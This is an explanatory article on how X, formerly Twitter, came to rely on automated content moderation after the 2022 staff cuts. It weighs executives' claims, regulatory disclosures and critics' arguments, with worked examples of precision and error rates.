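# Automated enforcement at X after the cuts to human moderators

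## How Twitter moderated posts before and after the 2022 staff cuts

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a social network where people publish short posts, pictures and videos, most of them public. Its rules forbid threats, hateful abuse, spam and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things. Content moderation means finding posts and accounts that break those rules or the law and deciding what to do about them. Users send hundreds of millions of posts a day, far too many for people to read, so software and human reviewers have long shared the job. Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in late October 2022. Within three weeks, the company had dismissed about half of its employees and an undisclosed number of outside contractors, including people who reviewed posts, and its new management wanted software to do more of the moderation.

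How large a change that was depends on what Twitter had already automated, and on which part of the work one means by "automated".

### The path of one post

Twitter could learn that one user had threatened another in a reply either from a user's report or from its own software. DW's *Twitter's sacking of content moderators raises concerns* (2022) describes how software ordinarily scans each new post and flags anything that looks illegal or harmful for a person to review, who then decides whether it breaks the platform's rules or local law. This scanning is called automated detection. It is also proactive detection if it catches the threat before any user reports it.

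The scan relies on techniques that include classifiers, heuristics and hash matching. A classifier is a model trained on thousands of posts already marked as violating or harmless, which scores how likely a new post is to break a rule. A heuristic is a hand-written rule, such as one that catches any post containing a certain phrase from an account less than a day old. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024, the company uses heuristics to react quickly when a new kind of violation appears. Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded picture or video and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files, such as the list that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, supplies to platforms. The technique is well suited to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because a match requires no judgement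 about what a post means, but it cannot find newly made pictures, which are not on any list.

A flagged or reported post normally joins a queue for human review. X's April 2024 *DSA Transparency Report* mentions software heuristics that set the order in which reviewers see posts. Between April and September 2024, X also used "automated means" to close nearly 3,000 EU notices about the protection of minors, with the result "No Violation Found".

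A reviewer deciding what to do about the threatening reply would consider more than its wording. Twitter's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), written evidence to a committee of the British parliament, lists some of the context that counted: whether the target or a bystander had reported the post, how severe the violation was, and whether the author had broken rules before. In its 2024 report, X wrote that some posts go straight from a model's flag to a penalty without human review, depending on how accurate the model has been in the past.

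X can remove a post, hide it in a country where it breaks local law, or attach a restricted reach label, which leaves the post up but limits how widely X shows it. It can also suspend the account or lock it until the user takes a required action. The user may then appeal. In written answers to US senators in late 2020, Twitter said that employees typically settled appeals against suspensions by email. Four years later, X wrote that its moderation teams work on appeals as well as initial reports, which leaves unclear how many appeals software settles before a person sees them.

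A company may call its moderation automated because software flags posts, determines penalties, or handles objections. Here, "automated enforcement" means only cases in which software both flags and penalises without a person deciding first.

### Counting mistakes: an invented example

Suppose that 10,000 replies appear in an hour and 100 of them contain real threats. A classifier flags 80 replies, of which 60 are threats and 20 are jokes, quotations or song lyrics. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, is 75 percent. It misses 40 of the 100 threats, so its miss rate is 40 percent. If engineers lower the score at which it flags a post, it might catch 85 threats while flagging 200 replies. The miss rate would fall to 15 percent, but precision would fall to about 43 percent. Someone has to choose between these settings, and that is easier when a person checks each flag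 before the platform acts against the user.

Now suppose that software immediately penalises the users who posted the original 80 replies. Sixteen appeal, an appeal rate of 20 percent, and eight of them win, an overturn rate of 50 percent. Only a quarter of all the penalties were wrong, so the overturn rate overstates the share of mistakes. But if wronged users seldom appeal, or if whoever hears the appeals repeats the original mistake, even a bad system will show few reversals. The 40 missed threats do not appear in these figures, since nobody appeals against a penalty that was never imposed. X's EU report offers appeals and reversals as its indicators of error, but they are an imperfect measure of wrongful penalties and do not measure missed violations.

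### What Twitter had automated by mid-2022

Software already did much of the detection before the 2022 staff cuts. According to Twitter's evidence to parliament, the company announced in October 2019 that software, rather than user reports, had brought more than half of the abusive content it acted on to its human reviewers. Twitter put the share at 65 percent for the second half of 2020.

The shares were higher for the most serious material. In the same six months, Twitter suspended 464,804 accounts for child sexual exploitation, 90 percent of which it had identified proactively with in-house tools and shared lists of hashes. For terrorism and violent extremism, the figure was 96 percent. Twitter's next half-yearly report gave 89 percent for child exploitation, and Search Engine Journal quotes 91 percent from the one after that, for July to December 2021. These percentages are the share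 of suspended accounts that Twitter found without a user's help. They exclude accounts it missed, so a platform that overlooked most of the child sexual abuse material on its service could still report 90 percent.

Twitter also used automated enforcement, most plainly against spam. Twitter's *Sharing our latest transparency update, marking decade long commitment* (2022) explains that when the company detected suspicious levels of activity, it might lock an account and ask the user for a phone number or a reCAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. According to Twitter, its automated systems challenged 4.5 million accounts in the first half of 2020 that were targeting discussions of COVID-19 with spam or manipulation. A person challenged by mistake could, in principle, pass the test and continue using the account.

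Twitter was more cautious about automating decisions on abuse, where a mistake harms the user more. In March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted its review teams, Twitter (2020) announced that it was using machine learning and automation for a wide range of actions against abusive and manipulative content. It warned that software can lack the context that people bring and would make mistakes, so it promised not to permanently suspend any account based on software alone.

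The changes in Twitter's enforcement during 2020 are the nearest thing to a trial run of the later cuts. Twitter reported that in the first half of the year it acted on 34 percent fewer accounts for abuse than in the previous half-year, 35 percent fewer for hateful conduct and 49 percent fewer for promoting suicide or self-harm. Enforcement against non-consensual nudity fell by 58 percent, while removals for terrorism rose by 5 percent and enforcement against child exploitation rose by 68 percent. In the second half of the year, Twitter acted on 142 percent more accounts for abuse and 77 percent more for hateful conduct than in the first half.

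The pattern suggests that extra automation did not make up for missing reviewers where decisions depend on context, and that enforcement held up better where platforms can share lists of known files. The evidence is weak, however. Twitter blamed the disruption for some of the changes, but users' behaviour also shifted that year, the company widened its rule on hateful conduct in March, and it credited part of the later recovery to more precise machine learning. It attributed the rise in child exploitation cases to larger teams, which does not support replacing people with automation.

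Twitter's reports from before the takeover do not give the share of penalties imposed without a human decision, so readers cannot tell how far the company relied on software. In a February 2022 report to the European Commission and the Irish data protection authority, Twitter (2022) described systems that flagged suspected child exploitation for human moderators, who made the decisions. Twitter also said it did not track the accounts it reviewed and then left alone, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of the flags. For January to June 2022, the last full half-year before the takeover, Twitter published totals by policy, including 6.6 million pieces of content that it made users remove and 1.6 million suspended accounts, but did not separate automated decisions from human ones. The reports therefore provide a fair baseline for comparing proactive detection at X with that at the old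 Twitter, but almost no baseline for automated enforcement.

Human review was already in poor shape before Musk arrived. In August 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, disclosed an assessment of Twitter's work against misinformation by the Alethea Group, a consultancy. Just Security's *Whistleblower Documents Show Problems in Twitter’s Handling of ‘Election Integrity’* (2022) quotes its findings that teams were short-staffed and used "manual and outdated tools", and that putting a warning on a single tweet took at least five different programs. The team responsible for site integrity had no Japanese speakers, although the company had made Japan's July 2022 election a priority. Many moderators fell back on Google Translate, according to Business Report (2022). The assessment covered only misinformation, but it shows that Twitter in early 2022 was not a model of careful human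 judgement.

### The cuts, November 2022 to January 2023

Moderation at Twitter depended on three groups of workers. Employees in the trust and safety organisation wrote the rules and handled difficult cases. Contract moderators, who worked for outside firms, read most of the posts queued for review. Safety engineers and data scientists built and maintained the classifiers, heuristics and review tools. A single figure for staff cuts doesn't show which of these workers the company lost.

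On 4 November 2022 Twitter laid off roughly 3,700 employees, about half its staff. Yoel Roth, then its head of content moderation, said that the layoffs had cut 15 percent of the trust and safety organisation and had affected front-line moderators least. He resigned soon afterwards.

On 12 November contractors were locked out of their work accounts. Twitter did not say how many, but *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) cites an estimate of more than 3,000 from Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles. Roberts pointed out that Twitter's contractors did many jobs besides moderation, but that almost all its moderators were contractors. Roth's 15 percent figure covered employees and came before this round, so it is little help in working out how many reviewers remained.

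Melissa Ingle, a data scientist who wrote algorithms to find political misinformation in the United States, Brazil, Japan and elsewhere, was one of the contractors who lost their jobs that day. Her dismissal shows that the November cuts also affected people who maintained the automated detection. Ingle told DW that after the takeover "the only instruction we got" was to automate. This is the account of one former worker who had reason to be angry, but it fits what the company's managers later said publicly.

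Twitter cut at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore on the night of Friday, 6 January 2023, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters' *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation* (2023). They included the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region and workers on the teams for misinformation policy, state media and global appeals. Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, confirmed some cuts but said that thousands of people still moderated content and that the company had not cut the teams doing that work daily. Her statement is compatible with the loss of contractors in November if she meant only the January round, but it is hard to reconcile with what Roberts and the contractors described if she meant the whole period. Figures by type of job were not available until Australia's regulator compelled the company to supply them.

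### Three laws that made X disclose more

Twitter had already replaced its formal transparency report with a short summary for the first half of 2022, and much of what outsiders have learned since comes from disclosures required by law. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest obligations on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, including X. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) sets out their duty to publish regular figures on removals, appeals and their use of automation in moderation. They must also give users a statement of reasons when restricting their posts or accounts, and file it in a public database run by the European Commission, which *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes. They must handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by software alone, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Under Australia's Online Safety Act of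 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can send a platform a legal notice with specific questions about its staffing, tools and response times, and can seek penalties if it fails to answer properly. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content on their service, and to run proportionate systems for preventing it and for removing it quickly once they know of it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can demand information to check compliance and can fine a company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

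## X's case for relying on automation

X's executives have argued for automation in interviews, conference remarks and answers to legislators. Their combined argument is that software can deal with most violations sooner than people can, and that a smaller group of reviewers should handle the cases software cannot settle.

### Irwin's account, December 2022

Ella Irwin, Twitter's new head of trust and safety, first made this case to Reuters on 1 December 2022, five weeks after Elon Musk's takeover. Arab News' *Twitter exec says moving fast on moderation, as harmful content surges* (2022) reproduces the interview. Irwin said that Twitter was relying more heavily on automation and had ended certain manual reviews. She said that Musk thought the company had relied too much on slow, labour-intensive human review, and that he had encouraged her team to "take more risks, move fast, get the platform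 safe".

Her clearest example came from child safety. Twitter had begun to take down tweets automatically when people with a record of accurate reports flagged them, an idea the company had discussed earlier but hesitated over. Carolina Christofoletti, a researcher at TRM Labs who specialises in child sexual abuse material, noticed that some posts now disappeared within 30 seconds of her report. A person still finds and judges each post, so this isn't strictly automated enforcement. Twitter had replaced its own reviewer's judgement with a trusted outsider's, which is sensible for reports from an expert like Christofoletti but not for those from ordinary users.

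Twitter was also restricting hashtags and searches that people often used to find abusive material, such as searches for "teen" pornography. Irwin accepted that this would affect "benign uses" of the same words, and said the company no longer had its past concerns about such side effects. For other violations, Twitter now preferred to limit a tweet's distribution rather than remove it. Former employees told Reuters that some of these changes had been planned since 2021, and Twitter's hateful conduct policy already allowed it to limit a tweet's reach before Musk arrived, so he mainly sped up a change that was already under way.

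Irwin said the new approach had led Twitter, working with the cybersecurity group Ghost Data, to take down about 44,000 accounts over child safety. She did not say over what period. Twitter was already suspending about 77,000 accounts a month for child sexual exploitation in late 2020, so the figure alone does not show an improvement.

Irwin argued that Twitter needed fewer manual reviews and still had plenty of reviewers. She said that the layoffs had not significantly affected the employees and contractors who worked on safety, although two people familiar with the cuts told Reuters that more than half of the engineers in that division had gone. In January 2023, she said that thousands of people still moderated content, and she told Reuters that some of that month's cuts fell in areas without enough work to justify the staff.

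### Yaccarino's testimony and the Austin centre

Linda Yaccarino, chief executive from June 2023, gave figures to support X's case for automation when a US Senate committee questioned her about child safety on 31 January 2024. *Written Testimony of Linda Yaccarino* (Yaccarino, 2024) reported that X suspended 12.4 million accounts for child sexual exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million in 2022. X also sent 850,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, over eight times Twitter's total for 2022. Until February 2023, an employee or contractor reviewed and wrote every such report. After that, software could suspend an account and send the report within minutes, "without human involvement", when an upload matched a known file.

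Here X identified a task that is well suited to software and that software had taken over completely. But the fully automated reports made up only a little over 50,000, or roughly 6 percent, of the total. Reports that moderators submitted by hand rose from an average of 6,300 a month to 64,000 a month between June and November 2023, an increase Yaccarino credited to better training. At that rate, moderators sent about 384,000 reports in six months. Much of the growth she presented as a success for X's new tools therefore came from trained people using them.

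The rise in suspensions does not prove that X caught a larger share of offenders either. In her spoken remarks in *An update on our work to tackle Child Sexual Exploitation on X*, Yaccarino (2024) said that the company now removed any account that engaged with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), not only those that posted it. In the same update, X reported that successful searches for known patterns of CSAM had fallen by over 99 percent since December 2022. X had by then blocked more than 2,500 search terms. Blocked searches fail by design, so the drop is weak evidence of how much material remained on the platform.

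Yaccarino's claims about text were more modest. In *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino*, Yaccarino (2024) told senators that in February 2023 X had launched its first model for finding posts that discuss child exploitation. She said the model had led to 65,000 suspensions, but X had restricted it to some languages and some users because of false positives. X also had employees with different language skills to review violations in text, she said.

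Yaccarino contradicted herself on staffing, or came close to it. She told the hearing that X had increased its trust and safety workforce, as Sankaran (2024) reported in *X chief Linda Yaccarino admits at Senate hearing platform needs more moderators*. *Linda Yaccarino Says X Needs More Moderators After All* (2024) gives the increase as 10 percent in 14 months. In written answers a week later, she listed 3,317 employees and contractors in May 2022, 2,849 in May 2023 and about 2,300 in February 2024. Both accounts can be true only if the workforce had fallen to about 2,100 by late 2022, recovered to 2,849 by May 2023 and then shrunk again.

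Days before the hearing, Wagner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas* that X also aimed to employ 100 full-time moderators at a new centre in Austin, mainly to work on child exploitation. Yaccarino argued that moving work from contractors to employees would reduce turnover, let reviewers specialise and improve quality checks. The idea was almost a year old. According to Robison (2024), in *Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk's X*, the company had hired a small team in the San Francisco Bay Area to test whether its own reviewers made better decisions than contractors, and had planned to grow from 75 people to 500. Musk preferred Austin because it was cheaper. By February 2024, Robison could find about a dozen recruits there on LinkedIn.

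The plan for the centre shows that X still wanted some human reviewers, but 100 hires would have replaced only a tenth of the roughly 1,000 people that trust and safety had lost since May 2022.

The boldest claim for automation came from one of Robison's sources, an unnamed former insider, who said AI could judge a post in about three seconds with 98 percent accuracy, while no company's human moderators did better than about 65 percent. The source did not explain what "accuracy" meant, and the figure is worth little without a definition. In the earlier invented example, 100 of the 10,000 replies posted in an hour are threats. Software that judged 98 percent of the threats and 98 percent of the harmless replies correctly would catch 98 threats but also flag 198 harmless replies, so its precision would be 33 percent. Software that flagged nothing would be 99 percent accurate, because 9,900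 of the replies are harmless.

### "More effective" than people, May 2024

On 14 May 2024, Anna Zizola, who led X's policy work in the EU, defended a cut in moderators that had just prompted questions from the European Commission. In X's bluntest public statement on automation, she told a conference in Brussels that "it's more effective to have automated tools than human resources" (Kroet, *X seeks DSA compliance with auto content check, company says*). She said that X's trust and safety department had reached this view after a lengthy assessment, and that the company had hired more people for its threat disruption team.

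Zizola's remark is good evidence of what X believed in 2024, but it is very weak evidence that X was right. Kroet reports no figures from that assessment, and "effective" could mean faster, cheaper, more accurate or able to cover more posts. A system can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, software that rejected every user report on arrival would be very fast, but it would wrongly reject all the valid ones.

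### Grok and the supposed end of human moderation

In October 2025 Musk wrote that Grok, an AI model built by his company xAI, would "literally read every post and watch every video" on X, more than 100 million a day, to recommend the posts most likely to interest each user. X would delete the heuristics that had helped to rank posts. IBTimes UK's *Is Elon Musk About to Let AI Run X?* reported this under a headline about the rumoured end of human moderation. Ranking and moderation overlap, since a system that chooses what people see can also reduce how many people see a post, but Musk had not announced that Grok would decide penalties or that reviewers would leave.

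X's later statements suggest the opposite. In *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, Fernández (2026) told British MPs in April 2026 that X moderates with machine learning models, heuristics and large language models. He did not say whether these include Grok, which is also a large language model. He wrote that high-confidence flags typically lead to automatic action, while less certain ones go to human reviewers. People also check samples of a new system's decisions before X switches it on. X's *United Kingdom Online Safety Information* is a little more cautious, stating that automatic action happens only "in some cases".

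Fernández also described a supporting role for AI in Community Notes, the scheme through which users add context to misleading posts. He told the March hearing that AI can now draft a note but that contributors still rate it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026).

X has claimed that people should review less and that software should act alone where the company trusts it. Irwin, Yaccarino and Fernández all described a system that still had human reviewers, although critics and admirers sometimes say X has abolished them. Even Zizola only compared tools with staff and did not announce that the staff would go.

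X's latest claims of success concern spam. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to post replies. According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, Bier said that X now responds to new spamming methods within 12 to 18 hours, whereas the same problem "would fester for months" at the old Twitter.

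### Testing the premises

X's executives gave four reasons for relying on automation, though separately and sometimes only by implication: people cannot keep up with the volume of posts, software acts faster, most violations are spam or copies of known illegal files, and limiting a post's reach makes mistakes less harmful.

X has too many posts for people to review them all, but this only partly supports its case for relying on automation. X said in 2023 that users wrote 100 million original posts and 100 million replies a day, according to Social Media Today. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each could read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so X would need almost 70,000 reviewers a day. But nobody proposes reviewing every post. Reviewers need to see only what software or users flag, and whether they can keep up depends on the kind of violation.

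Fernández reported 465.9 million suspensions for spam and platform manipulation in the year to September 2024, or nearly 1.3 million a day. At one minute each, those decisions would occupy more than 2,600 reviewers daily, more than X's entire trust and safety workforce in early 2024. X therefore has to let software suspend spammers without human review first. The 12.4 million suspensions for child exploitation in 2023 come to about 34,000 a day, which would occupy about 70 reviewers at one minute each or 350 at five minutes. The actual workload would be higher because reviewers would also see mistaken flags, but a company of X's size could still choose to have people make those decisions.

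Volume also does not explain the timing of the cuts. According to Yaccarino's figures, daily users rose 3 percent, from about 238 million on Twitter in 2022 to 245 million on X in 2023. Twitter already used software to cope with that scale, so X needs another reason for employing fewer people.

TikTok has made the same argument. Alistair Law, one of its policy directors, told MPs at the March hearing that automation was critical because users uploaded 100 million videos every day. He confirmed that the company had cut trust and safety jobs, and said software had reduced the graphic material reaching its moderators by 76 percent. Sparing people from watching abuse is a benefit that X could also claim. Law also said that TikTok had tested its changes for speed and efficacy and had given some of the results to Ofcom.

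Speed matters because a harmful post does most of its damage while people are seeing it. Christofoletti's 30 seconds and the automated reports to the American clearing house show what software can do when it has something reliable to act on. But speed doesn't correct wrong decisions or help with posts the software never flags. Platforms can also act quickly and still use human judgement. Law said TikTok takes a post out of its main feed while fact-checkers assess it, then restores it, removes it or keeps it out of the feed. X could do something similar with posts that its software flags but cannot decide on.

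Spam accounts for most of X's suspensions, but the count is a poor guide to where reviewers are needed, because one spammer may open thousands of accounts and a single credible threat may do more harm than all of them. Hash matching covers the known illegal files, but X's trouble with its text model suggests that automation has less of an advantage when the task is to interpret what someone means. Automated spam enforcement also needs engineers to keep rebuilding it, because spammers change their methods. Bier described one who had switched methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each in turn, and he credited a team that was "standing by" for the next move.

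The premise about reach limits could justify automation even where software is often unsure. Suppose that a post has a probability *p* of breaking a rule, that leaving a real violation alone does harm *M*, and that penalising an innocent post does harm *W*. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If *M* is 4 and a wrongful suspension does 16 units of harm, software should suspend only when it is more than 80 percent sure. If a wrongful reach limit does 1 unit of harm, software may limit reach whenever it is more than 20 percent sure. Fernández described a looser version of this reasoning when he wrote that X weighs false positives against the ease of reversing a penalty and the severity of missing a violation.

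The calculation overstates the case for reach limits because it assumes that they prevent as much harm as removal. Anyone who goes to the author's profile can still read a restricted post. If the limit prevents only half the harm, the benefit of acting falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33 percent. Less harmful mistakes also justify a lower threshold, which leads to more mistakes. At a threshold of 20 percent, four out of five posts that only just qualify are innocent. And a mistake does little harm only if the author finds out and can reverse it in time. Yaccarino admitted that the company had "not historically been transparent" about limiting reach, and said that it now attached visible labels under certain policies, including the one on hateful conduct. But a post about breaking news will have lost most of its audience by the time an appeal succeeds.

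X usually punishes child exploitation with permanent suspension, so reach limits have little bearing on it. They matter most for hateful posts, where X has asked the public to trust that they work. In November 2022 Musk said that views of hate speech were falling, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted a sharp rise in hateful tweets. Tech Policy Press' *What are the politics of a platform* points out that both may have been right, because outsiders can count posts but only X can measure how often people see them. X has never released the data that would settle the question.

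## The case against thinner human review

Regulators and anti-hate groups complain that too much harmful material stays on X. Civil liberties groups and suspended users complain that software punishes people for lawful speech and that nobody competent reviews their appeals. Both complaints count against thinner human review, but X could easily satisfy one group by making the other's problem worse.

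### Harmful posts that stay up

A post that X's software misses may reach people well beyond its author's followers. In its August 2025 risk assessment under the DSA, X (2025) acknowledged that posts and accounts remain eligible for recommendation until its systems flag them. It also wrote that most user reports between July 2024 and June 2025 concerned hateful conduct, abuse and harassment, or violent content. X points out that reports are an imperfect guide to what is on the platform, but decisions in these categories often depend on what somebody meant. If software is weakest in these categories, cutting reviewers does the most damage to moderation of the content that users report most.

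In May 2024, the European Commission asked X about its shrinking moderation teams as part of a formal investigation opened five months earlier. As Kroet reported, Anna Zizola told the Brussels conference that the cut in moderators was not a sign of non-compliance. She was right in the narrow sense that the DSA sets no minimum number of moderators, but the Commission can still ask whether software catches what the departed reviewers caught. In October 2026, Ofcom still had "ongoing concerns" about how effectively X took down illegal posts, even though the company had reviewed UK reports of suspected hate and terror content within the times it had promised.

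Anti-hate groups add that some accounts matter far more than others. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) criticises inconsistent enforcement against accounts that repeatedly spread hate to large audiences. It is a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and it is about moderation generally. But the problem it identifies affects any platform that measures its performance by the share of posts it moderates correctly, because that figure gives a post with ten readers the same weight as one with ten million.

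### Lawful speech that software punishes

York and McSherry (2026) set out the civil liberties case in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part series for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. They argue that automated systems reproduce existing biases and struggle with context, and that their mistakes fall disproportionately on journalists, activists, artists and marginalised groups. One reason is that these people often post the same words and pictures as offenders. For example, a witness documenting a bombing may upload the same footage as a militant celebrating it.

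After Google began using machine learning against terrorist videos in 2017, human rights groups found that footage they relied on was disappearing from YouTube. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) reports that the Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, has helped restore more than 650,000 items across several platforms.

EFF also cites documents that Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked in 2021. According to the documents, Meta's algorithms for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This most plausibly means that 77 percent of the deletions were mistakes, not that Meta deleted 77 percent of all harmless Arabic posts. The figure shows how badly such a system can fail, but it is several years old and comes from another company, so it doesn't measure how X's systems perform.

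An appeal should catch these mistakes, but software that missed the irony in a post may well miss it again. EFF therefore wants human reviewers to decide appeals promptly, after the user has had a chance to explain the context. X's *TERREG Report 2025* records 4,351 EU complaints about enforcement of the company's policy on violent and hateful groups, 450 of which X granted. These figures alone can't show whether X meets EFF's standard.

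EFF no longer asks platforms to give up automation. In 2019 it wrote that moderation was a dangerous job but that companies could not "look to robots" instead. In 2020 it accepted automation during the pandemic if companies kept it temporary, transparent and easy to appeal against. By July 2026 EFF was calling automation a permanent feature of online platforms and asking only under what conditions companies should use it. This makes its case harder for X to dismiss, because X can't answer it by pointing out that automation is indispensable.

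### More human judgement, but how much removal?

Both groups of critics want people to make more of the difficult decisions. EFF's first recommendation is that software should "help, not replace" moderators by flagging and prioritizing posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Eliska Pirkova, a policy analyst at Access Now, another digital rights group, told DW after the 2022 cuts that she expected toxic content to target minorities in particular. Minority users may well face both more abuse and more wrongful removals.

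In the invented example of 10,000 replies, reviewers could help with both problems. Software acting alone at the stricter setting penalised 60 threats and 20 harmless replies. The looser setting flagged 200 replies, 85 of them threats. If people checked all 200 before X acted and judged nine in ten correctly, X would penalise about 77 threats and 12 harmless replies.

The improvement depends on good reviewers, who would have to be right at least 83 percent of the time to beat the software on both counts. If they were right only 65 percent of the time, as Robison's unnamed source claimed human moderators are, they would penalise about 55 threats and 40 harmless replies, and X would do better to use the software alone at its stricter setting.

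Even if X hired more reviewers and all of them were excellent, the critics would still disagree about posts whose meaning is clear, because they disagree about what the rules should be. For example, a reviewer can see that a post calling immigrants a plague on the town is contemptuous and, in many countries, lawful. An anti-hate group may want X to remove it, while a civil liberties group may want X to leave it up.

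They also disagree about what the law should demand. EFF wants legislators to avoid laws that "effectively or explicitly" require automated moderation. Kayyali argues that the EU has pushed platforms towards automation through its terrorist content regulation and parts of the DSA, while expecting them to protect fundamental rights. Kayyali adds that campaigners and lawmakers have asked for both more and less automation, sometimes without understanding what they were asking for.

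Tight deadlines explain little of X's automation, though they could encourage it. X says it withholds terrorist content in the EU within an hour of a valid removal order, using partly automated tools, but it received only 15 such orders in 2025. In the UK, X has committed to handling reports of suspected hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, which leaves time for a person to look at them. Ofcom is monitoring that commitment.

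### How well people and software read context

"You're dead" may be a stalker's threat or a joke between friends playing a game. Melissa Ingle, the dismissed data scientist, told DW that platforms often need people to recognise subtle cues such as sarcasm. In its April 2024 report, X said its moderators "use important context". X's models can take in a post's text, pictures and "other characteristics", but it did not say whether these include the history between two users.

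Defenders of automation can reply that people also misread posts and disagree with one another. X's risk assessment lists moderator bias among the causes of wrong decisions. Reviewers used to decide by comparing a post with the policy, so different people could apply the criteria differently. X now has them answer a fixed series of questions that leads to a decision. This should make reviewers more consistent, but they will all misjudge a post if the questions leave out the detail that matters.

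Newer software may also interpret context better than the classifiers of 2022. Kayyali notes that some researchers expect large language models, which X now uses too, to apply many policies more accurately. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes Meta's claim that its latest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and find 10 percent more violations. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often remove posts they should leave up. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figure is an average and the systems may still perform poorly in particular languages.

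The claim that software cannot understand context is harder to defend now than it was in 2022, but critics can still ask X to show how well its own systems understand it. X's appeal figures are little help because software and people handled different mixes of cases. Between October 2023 and March 2024, X reversed 17 percent of the automated penalties that users contested and 9 percent of the manual ones.

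### Smaller languages and new slang

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and companies have fewer of them in smaller languages. A 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by EFF, found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke them. Poor data can cause a classifier to remove harmless posts or miss harmful ones. Meta's terrorism algorithms deleted harmless Arabic posts. Its automation took down only 0.2 percent of hate speech in Afghanistan, according to another leaked document that Kayyali cites.

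No company can employ reviewers for every language, and a mediocre model may do better than a reviewer who relies on Google Translate, as many did at Twitter in 2022. This defence of X would be stronger if the company had kept reviewers for the languages its software handled worst. Instead, by spring 2024 it had removed its moderators for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish, according to Kroet. X says it hires for the languages most common in the reports its moderators review. That is a reasonable way to divide a small staff, but it can leave a language with both a poor model and no reviewer.

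Abusers also change their vocabulary. New America, an American think tank, describes white supremacists who replaced ethnic slurs with company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo". A classifier trained on old abuse would not flag these words, and a heuristic that blocked them would also block ordinary mentions of the companies. X says that it trained its abuse model on violations it had previously detected, and concedes that "bad actors may stay a step ahead". Ingle feared that Twitter's filter would become "more and more porous" with too few people to update it.

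X can answer that engineers and investigators can keep up with new tricks, as they do against spam, and that it needs fewer of them than it would need reviewers. But spammers are detectable because they post in bulk, whereas X may first learn of a new slur from one user's report, which somebody has to understand. The need to adapt to new tricks is a good reason to keep skilled people, but a weaker reason to keep thousands of general reviewers.

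### Models that learn from reviewers

X's automated enforcement also depends on human reviewers. According to X's April 2024 report, the company trains or validates its models and heuristics on thousands of labels from trained human reviewers. In the next report, X referred to labels "including those" from human moderators, which allows for other sources, but it returned to the earlier wording in the 2025 risk assessment. Once a system is running, X monitors how often reviewers agree with the system's decisions.

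Fewer reviewers may mean fewer new labels for training the models and a weaker check on their decisions. If reviewers see only posts that software has flagged, their decisions can help correct its false alarms but not the threats it missed. X says its training data also include random samples and other posts. This is the right remedy, though reviewers must check many randomly sampled posts to find rare violations.

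In the invented example, one reply in 100 is a threat, so reviewers would have to read about 50,000 random replies to find 500 threats. At ten seconds each, that would take one person about 17 eight-hour shifts, a trivial amount of work. If only one reply in 10,000 were a threat, the same task would take more than 1,700 shifts, for one rule in one language. A small team could probably keep the labels up to date for common violations in English, but it would have much more trouble with rare violations and small languages.

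X could use a large language model instead of human reviewers to produce labels. Comparing the results with human decisions would then matter more, because two models may share the same blind spots. That comparison is also imperfect, because reviewers who have passed a bias on to the software will tend to agree with it. Thinner review could plausibly weaken later models, but this remains a prediction about X. The company describes its check on agreement between its models and people but does not give the agreement rate, which might show whether the models have deteriorated since the cuts.

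### The harm to reviewers and the volume of posts

Human review can harm the people who do it. In 2019 EFF cited reports of moderators who earned as little as $6 a day and suffered traumatic working conditions. X says its reviewers have access to mental health professionals and must take part in a wellness plan, which is an admission that the work can hurt them. EFF accepts that automation can spare people some of this, but points out that people who label the models' training data face similar conditions. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) adds that many of these labelers now look likely to lose their jobs to the models they trained.

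Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who complains that critics object to the trauma when people moderate and to the lost jobs and accountability when AI does. That is a fair criticism of those who reject both options, but EFF, at least, has proposed dividing the work between people and software. The harm to reviewers is a strong reason to let software remove known videos of child abuse, but a much weaker reason to let it decide an appeal about a sarcastic remark.

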